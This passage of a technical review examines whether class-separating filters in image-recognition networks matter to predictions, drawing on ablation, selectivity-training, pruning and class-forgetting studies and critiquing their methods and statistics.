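Xu and colleagues use both measures to compare CaffeNet with a second network, VGG_M_1024, and conclude that deeper networks learn better features. For "bottle", they find two filters in VGG_M_1024 that each detect the class well alone, but none in CaffeNet. They also compare the CPM of the top five filters for each class and take the results as further support.

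But the second network has the same depth as CaffeNet and is wider, according to *Fast R-CNN* (2015), the paper that introduced the detector. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues designed the second network and list its layers in *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014). The "1024" in its name is the width of its last hidden layer, which is fully connected.

| Filters in convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
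|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 | 1,376 |
| VGG_M_1024 | 96 | 256 | 512 | 512 | 512 | 1,888 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the better features to "the larger capacity in deeper convolution layers", which refers to extra width in the later layers. Their comparison might therefore support a claim about width, but it doesn't isolate width either. Unlike VGG_M_1024, CaffeNet splits some layers into two groups of filters that don't share inputs, a workaround for the limited memory of early graphics cards. VGG_M_1024 also uses smaller filters in its first layer, 7 × 7 pixels instead of 11 × 11, and moves them in smaller steps.

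The larger layer also has an advantage in any comparison of the best filters. If the filters in both networks had the same distribution of scores, the best of the 768 fifth-layer filters would still come from VGG_M_1024 two times out of three, because it has twice as many filters in that layer. Comparing the best five filters in random samples of 256 from each network would remove this advantage.

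### Keeping filters that do different work

The pruning method CoSeP, which Levin and Singer presented in 2025 and revised in 2026, is designed to avoid keeping several filters that separate the same classes. It gives each filter a profile that lists how well the filter separates each pair of classes. Each entry is a Jeffries-Matusita distance, which runs from 0 to 2. With ten classes, a profile has 45 entries.

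Three invented filters and three classes are enough to show the idea.

| Filter | Dog–cat | Dog–bus | Cat–bus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bus filter | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.23 |
| Second bus filter | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.20 |
| Dog filter | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.83 |

Keeping the two filters with the highest averages would leave two bus filters and almost no way to tell dogs from cats. If we treat the profiles as points in space, the bus filters are only 0.17 apart, while the dog filter is about 2 away from both. Grouping nearby filters and keeping one from each group therefore leaves a bus filter and the dog filter.

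CoSeP does this one layer at a time:

1. It calculates the profile of every filter in the layer.
2. It sorts the profiles into k clusters with k-medoids, an algorithm that picks k filters as cluster centres, called medoids, and assigns every other filter to the nearest one. It repeats this for each k from 2 up to the number of filters.
3. For each k, it calculates how compact and well separated the clusters are. If a filter is at distance a from its own cluster's centre and at an average distance b from the other centres, it gets a value of 1 − a/b, and the method averages these values over the layer.
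4. It fits a smooth curve to the averages and looks for the point where additional clusters stop helping much. This sets the number of filters to keep.
5. It keeps the filter with the largest weights in each cluster and removes the others.
6. It retrains the network briefly, using a quarter of the training images, before moving on to the next layer.

The fourth step is necessary because the average is highest, at 1, when every filter has its own cluster. In that case, a is zero for all of them and none are removed.

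Levin and Singer call the choice of k automatic, but it depends on the degree of the polynomial they fit. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, their choice of degree 2 leaves 44% of the computation and an accuracy of 76.98%, slightly above the original network's 76.32%. Degree 3 leaves 37% of the computation but lowers the accuracy to 73.98%. They justify degree 2 by comparing such results on the networks they tested, so a user with a different network might have to check the degree again.

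CoSeP chooses which filter to keep from each cluster by weight size, not by how well the filter separates classes. To test this rule, Levin and Singer changed only which filter they kept from each cluster. For ResNet-50, keeping the medoid gave an accuracy of 76.40%, about 0.6 points below the full method. Keeping a random filter did worse than keeping the medoid on every network they tested. These comparisons support choosing by weight size, but they can't show how much the clustering contributes, because all the versions use the same clusters. Weight size also depends partly on an arbitrary scale, so rescaling a filter without changing what the network computes could change which filter CoSeP keeps.

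Two filters can have the same profile without being redundant. Profiles can distinguish the wheel filter from the window filter, because the first separates cars poorly from bicycles and the second separates them poorly from houses. But a profile shows only how well a filter separates each pair of classes, not which images it gets wrong. Two filters can have identical profiles whether their responses to images of the same class have a correlation of 0.9 or −0.8, although the second filter adds almost nothing in the first case and a great deal in the other. In either case, CoSeP would put both filters in the same cluster and remove at least one. Measuring the correlation would reveal the difference, and it requires only the responses that the program has already calculated.

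## Does a high-scoring filter matter to the network's predictions?

A class-separation score measures how closely a filter's response is associated with an image's label, but it doesn't measure what the rest of the network does with that response. To find that out, researchers have to alter the network and see how its predictions change. They can switch the filter off, change how selective the filters become during training, or permanently remove low-scoring filters.

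### Why separation and importance can differ

The next layer multiplies each filter's response by a weight, and that weight can be tiny even if the filter separates a class well. Filter A from the earlier sections has a mean response of 6 to dogs and 3 to everything else. With a weight of 0.01, it raises the total for a dog by only 0.03 on average compared with other images. If the remaining filters raise the total by 5, switching filter A off will change almost no predictions, even though its total variation distance for dogs is 0.615.

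A network may also contain two copies of a good dog detector. Switching off one copy may do little harm, even if the network can't recognise dogs with both switched off.

Conversely, a network can depend on a filter that does not separate the object classes. The brightness filter G, for example, is useful only because the next layer can subtract its response from filter F's.

One weakness of ablation is that setting a filter to zero can affect the network even if the filter carries no information. For example, if a filter gives a response of 5 to every image, setting it to zero still changes every sum in the next layer that uses it. Holding the filter at its mean response would avoid this. But when Morcos and colleagues tried both methods on CIFAR-10 networks, holding filters at their means did more damage, so they used zero in all their experiments. One possible reason is that many filters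 give a response of exactly zero to most images and hardly ever give their mean.

### Selective filters and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues ablated, or switched off, units one at a time in three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they set the unit's whole feature map to zero. They measured how much the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, rose on test images, and compared this increase with the unit's class selectivity index, which is based on its mean response to each class.

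The selectivity index hardly predicted how much damage ablating a unit did. For the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 would mean that ablating a more selective unit always did more damage. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating more selective filters tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective filters did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Mutual information predicted the damage no better.

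The negative correlation for CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret because it combines all the layers. The same study found that selectivity rises with depth and that ablating early filters does more damage, which would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within every layer. When the researchers analyzed each layer separately, most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Their suggestion that selective filters may harm a network therefore has little support in the later layers, where people usually look for class detectors.

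### Damage to individual classes

The loss over all test images can hide a large effect on one class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured the accuracy for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes.

One fifth-layer filter in the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for "youth hostel" fell by 23% and for "bedroom" by 15%. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 percentage points in one class lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points. Switching off a waterfall filter cut accuracy for "waterfall" by 50%. More than half of the fifth-layer filters caused a drop of over 10% in at least one class when switched off, while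 no filter in the three layers shown lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%.

The worst-hit class in Places is picked from 365 classes for having the largest drop, so chance makes the damage look larger. Suppose ablating a filter changed predictions from right to wrong for an average of 2.5% of the images in each class, and from wrong to right for another 2.5%. Overall accuracy would stay about the same, but with 200 test images per class, the worst-hit Places class would typically lose about 5 points. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, the worst-hit class would lose about 10.

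A control experiment suggests that chance isn't the main explanation for the damage to the worst-hit class when a filter is switched off. Zhou and colleagues replaced the filters' outputs with random mixtures of them, switched off one mixture and then reversed the mixing. Chance would inflate the damage in both cases, but switching off a mixture hurt the worst-hit class less than switching off a single filter did.

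The study's results for overall accuracy also match those of Morcos and colleagues: removing more selective filters reduced it less. But removing those filters did more harm to the worst-affected class. (The paper appears to record a drop in accuracy as a negative number, so the signs of its correlations look reversed.) Both studies can be right, because a filter that serves one class out of hundreds may be vital for that class but barely affect average accuracy.

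Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to use a filter's selectivity for each class to predict which class's accuracy would fall most if the filter were removed. They trained it on filters from three copies of the network and tested it on filters from two others. It was right for 38.1% of the test filters, far better than guessing among 365 classes. Using the overlap between feature maps and labelled objects instead of selectivity raised this to 38.7%, a difference of three filters out of 512.

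Removing groups of filters has a larger effect. Removing the five filters that mattered most to a class reduced its accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random filters made almost no difference. But the researchers chose these filters by how much damage their removal caused, not by their selectivity, so although a few filters can be crucial, the result doesn't show that a separation score would find them.

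How much a single filter matters also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout in the fifth layer, which switched off a random half of that layer's filters at each training step. In the trained network, ablating any one filter in that layer did much less damage to individual classes, because the network had spread the information over more filters. Batch normalization also reduced class-specific damage.

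*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units matter for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none. Zhao and Zhang (2021) ranked the units for each class with an entropy score based on topology, the mathematics of shape, and tested the ranking by ablating units one after another. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of changing sets of units in an image generator and showed that similar methods work on classifiers.

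### Nine filters for each class

Some researchers define a discriminative filter by ablation rather than by separation. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, studied the 256 fifth-layer filters of an AlexNet trained to detect PASCAL VOC objects. For each filter and class, they calculated the average drop in the network's score for that class when they switched the filter off:

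δ = average over all images of the class of (score with the filter − score without it)

A filter counted as discriminative for a class if its δ was more than twice the standard deviation of the δ values of all 256 filters. On average, nine filters per class passed this test, and seven did for "car". Across 16 classes, 105 different filters passed, so the classes shared few of them.

The count of nine is partly a result of the definition, because about six of the 256 drops would exceed two standard deviations even if they were random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. Removing whole groups of filters gives stronger evidence.

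| Filters removed | Drop in the class score | Score left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.2 |
| All but the discriminative filters (about 247) | 28.8 | 40.4 |
| The discriminative filters (about 9) | 48.6 | 20.6 |

The network kept 58% of its original score for the class when only about nine filters were left, and 30% when those nine were removed and all the others stayed in place. A few filters therefore contribute more to the score than the rest of the layer, though the others also contribute.

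This experiment doesn't test whether class separation predicts importance, because the filters were selected by the drop in score and then evaluated by the same kind of drop. The score also comes only from images of the target class, so δ for "dog" wouldn't change if removing a filter made the network mistake cats for dogs.

To find out what the filters respond to, two expert annotators looked at the ten images of each class that activated each filter most. They counted a filter as responding to a semantic part, such as a wheel or a leg, if the same part was highlighted in at least seven of the images. On average, 7% of all filters met this standard for a given class, compared with 40% of the discriminative ones.

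About 18 filters per class responded to a recognisable part, but only about four of them were discriminative, meaning that they were among the filters that mattered most to the class score. The annotators could find no theme in 18% of the discriminative filters. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have overestimated how many filters detect parts because the influential ones are unusually easy to interpret.

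### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation can show what a finished network depends on, but not whether it had to develop selective filters in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by making selectivity part of the training goal:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity index

They averaged the index over the filters in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer. Since training reduces the loss, a negative α makes filters less selective and a positive α makes them more so. They trained 20 copies of the network for each setting.

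Moderately lowering selectivity improved the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet. With α at −1, the mean selectivity index fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. With α at −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when the index fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell almost to zero.

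Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest setting, and with α at 5, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%. One likely reason is that a filter with an index near 1 responds almost entirely to a single class. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, and the early layers of a ResNet-18 have only 64 filters each, so such filters couldn't cover every class. The researchers ruled out the simpler explanation that the filters had stopped responding to most images.

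A network trained against selectivity in single filters could still have selective combinations of filters. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of filters with the highest selectivity. The most selective combination they found was also less selective in the networks trained against selectivity, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it was about the same in every network. In those two layers, training had apparently spread the class information over several filters instead of removing it.

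The experiment also tested the selectivity index, which can fall even when a filter separates classes just as well. For example, a filter might have mean responses of 6 to dogs and 3 to everything else, with standard deviations of 0.3. Adding 10 to all its responses lowers its index from 0.33 to 0.10, but it still separates dogs from everything else just as well, and the next layer can subtract the 10. Another comparison showed that the networks had changed by more than such shifts could explain, but it didn't measure how much the responses to different classes overlapped. The study therefore shows that a network can do without a high selectivity index, but it doesn't show whether the network needs filters that separate classes.

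Earlier ablation results also conflict. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Amjad, Liu and Geiger that agreed with Morcos and colleagues when it removed single units, but found selectivity beneficial when it removed many in succession. They suggest that redundancy explains the difference, because another unit can replace a single missing one.

### Selective filters early in training

Why do networks develop selective filters if they can manage without them? In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. They divided the layers after the initial ones into four consecutive modules. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. Within a few epochs it fell in the first three modules but stayed high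 in the last.

They switched off filters in order of selectivity, starting with the highest, and compared the damage with that from switching filters off in random order. In the first three modules of the finished network, removing the most selective filters did less damage than removing random ones. In the last module, it did more. The index therefore predicts importance best near the output. Xu and colleagues calculated the Gaussian confusion measure for CaffeNet's last convolutional layer, where this result gives the most support to a separation score.

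Selective filters in the first and third modules mattered more in the early epochs than later, though removing random filters did more damage than removing selective ones at every stage. The trend over epochs was less clear in the second module.

The researchers then used the method of Leavitt and Morcos to suppress selectivity in the first three modules, with α at −20. Networks trained with this penalty from the start were clearly less accurate than normal ones, but those trained with it from the second epoch onwards did almost as well. Raising selectivity early on didn't help. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many selective filters in a finished network are left over from a short period when they were necessary.

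Part of the damage could come from the strength of the penalty. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of 6.9. With α at −20, a mean index of 0.35 adds another 7, so early training might reduce selectivity in ways that interfere with learning the classes. With α at −1, applying the penalty from the start made little difference. The experiment shows that strong suppression is harmful in the first epoch but not later, which is weaker evidence that the selective filters themselves are necessary.

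### Pruning as a test of separation

Pruning offers another test, because removing low-scoring filters should do little harm if a low separation score means that a filter is unimportant. In *TVSPrune*, Murti, Narshana and Bhattacharyya (2023) state the discriminative filters hypothesis that a well-trained network contains filters that separate classes, and that the others can be removed without affecting its predictions.

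The hypothesis can't be true of every possible network, since filter G separates nothing and is still essential to its partner. It may be roughly true of the networks that training usually produces. TVSPrune removed up to 60% of a network's parameters without retraining, with a 2% loss of accuracy. According to the paper, that was almost 10% better than the nearest competing method.

The method scores a filter by the total variation distance between its class-conditional distributions. In their later paper on DisCEdit, Murti and Bhattacharyya explain that TVSPrune uses the Hellinger distance to get a lower bound on this distance instead of calculating it directly. TVSPrune also assumes that the feature maps follow spherical Gaussian distributions. "Spherical" means that the response has the same spread at every position in the map and that the positions vary independently.

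Neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the image, so this assumption can make a filter look much better than it is. Suppose a map has 36 positions, and at each one the mean for dogs is half a standard deviation above the mean for other images. If the positions vary independently, the true distance is 0.87. If they all rise and fall together, the whole map carries no more information than one position, and the true distance is 0.20. The spherical formula gives a lower bound of 0.68 in both cases, which in the second case is more than three times the true distance.

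DisCEdit replaces the Gaussian assumption with the witness-function bounds described earlier. For pruning, its formula scores each filter by the class it separates worst. A perfect detector of one class would get a low score because it does little to separate the other classes. But Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that a class can depend heavily on a few filters. The formula is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the method removes filters that separate none of the classes.

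### What retraining hides

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after Murti and Bhattacharyya pruned networks and trained them further. CHIP looks for redundant feature maps and doesn't use class labels. The last column gives the results of removing the filters with the smallest weights.

| Network and dataset | Parameters removed | DisCEdit | TVSPrune | CHIP | Smallest weights |
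|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 75% | −1.32 | −1.54 | −1.62 | −2.31 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 61% | −1.21 | −1.92 | −1.77 | −6.21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41% | −2.58 | −2.74 | −2.76 | −4.45 |

DisCEdit has the smallest loss in every row, but CHIP comes close without using any information about the classes. CHIP also does better than TVSPrune in three of the paper's five comparisons between them.

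These results are weak evidence of whether the network needed the removed filters, because the remaining filters can learn to compensate during retraining. The paper describes the retraining of the ResNet-50 as minimal, but its experimental section reports 100 epochs, more than the 90 that Ranadive and colleagues used to train the same kind of network from scratch. That gave the network plenty of time to learn a substitute for any essential filter that pruning removed. In the six-metric comparison by Liu and colleagues, retraining also removed most of the differences between the scores.

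Accuracy measured immediately after pruning is better evidence, since nothing else in the network has changed. But a good result could still mean only that the network had more filters than it needed. Comparing it with the result of removing filters at random helps to show whether the scores made a difference. If a network has 92% accuracy after losing the lowest-scoring 40% of its filters and 91% after losing a random 40%, choosing by score has gained only one percentage point.

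For a fair comparison, the random version should remove the same number of filters from each layer, because some layers are more sensitive to pruning than others. Researchers should also repeat the draw several times, since one random selection may be lucky. TVSPrune's LDIFF score measures how far a layer mixes filters that separate classes with filters that don't. According to the paper, it also indicates how well random pruning will work in that layer. To account for differences between layers, *Filter Pruning via Feature Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* first finds the layers that have little effect on the network's output, then prunes only within those. It judges each filter by how consistently its strongest responses belong to one class.

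If pruning by score beats random removal, the low-scoring filters are easier to do without, but a high-scoring filter may still be unnecessary because others serve the same function. Levin and Singer make this objection to per-filter scores. CoSeP's lead over random removal reflects its whole procedure, including how it groups filters and how many it keeps in each layer.

Testing whether high-scoring filters matter requires removing them and checking whether this harms the network's predictions more than removing the same number of filters at random. Ranadive and colleagues ran this test using the selectivity index and found greater harm only in the last module.

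### Making a network forget a class

Murti and Bhattacharyya's DisCEdit also has a version that removes the filters with the highest separation scores for one class, to make the network forget that class. This tests a separation score more directly than the ablations of Gonzalez-Garcia or Zhou and their colleagues, because it selects filters by how well they separate the class rather than by how much damage their removal causes.

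They calculated the scores from 256 images of the class and 1,024 images of the others. In VGG-16 they considered only the last eight layers, and in ResNet-56 only the last block. Before any retraining, they had removed 5.4% of the weights in VGG-16 and 1.8% in ResNet-56. The table gives the accuracy left afterwards. (The paper's caption calls these figures drops in accuracy, but that would mean the method spared the class it was supposed to remove.)

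| Network and dataset | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 8.7% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 16.3% | 85.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 11.3% | 68.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 31.1% | 60.4% |

After the removal, VGG-16 lost nearly all its ability to recognise the chosen CIFAR-10 class but still classified most other images correctly. If the removal had damaged the network generally, accuracy would have fallen about equally for every class. A high separation score can therefore identify a group of filters that matters to a class, at least in the later layers. This doesn't show that each filter in the group matters by itself.

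The method worked less well for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. Murti and Bhattacharyya attribute this to the network having fewer filters in a layer than there are classes, so filters must serve several classes. Removing the filters for one class then also harms predictions for other classes.

The researchers also retrained the networks for one epoch using only images of the other classes. Unless they first removed many more filters than before, retraining made the network better at recognising the forgotten class, even without images of it. The remaining filters must still have carried information about the class that the network could learn to use. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the researchers removed more filters before retraining, bringing the share of weights removed to 18.4%. Accuracy on the other classes then rose to 91.6%, while accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 3.7%.
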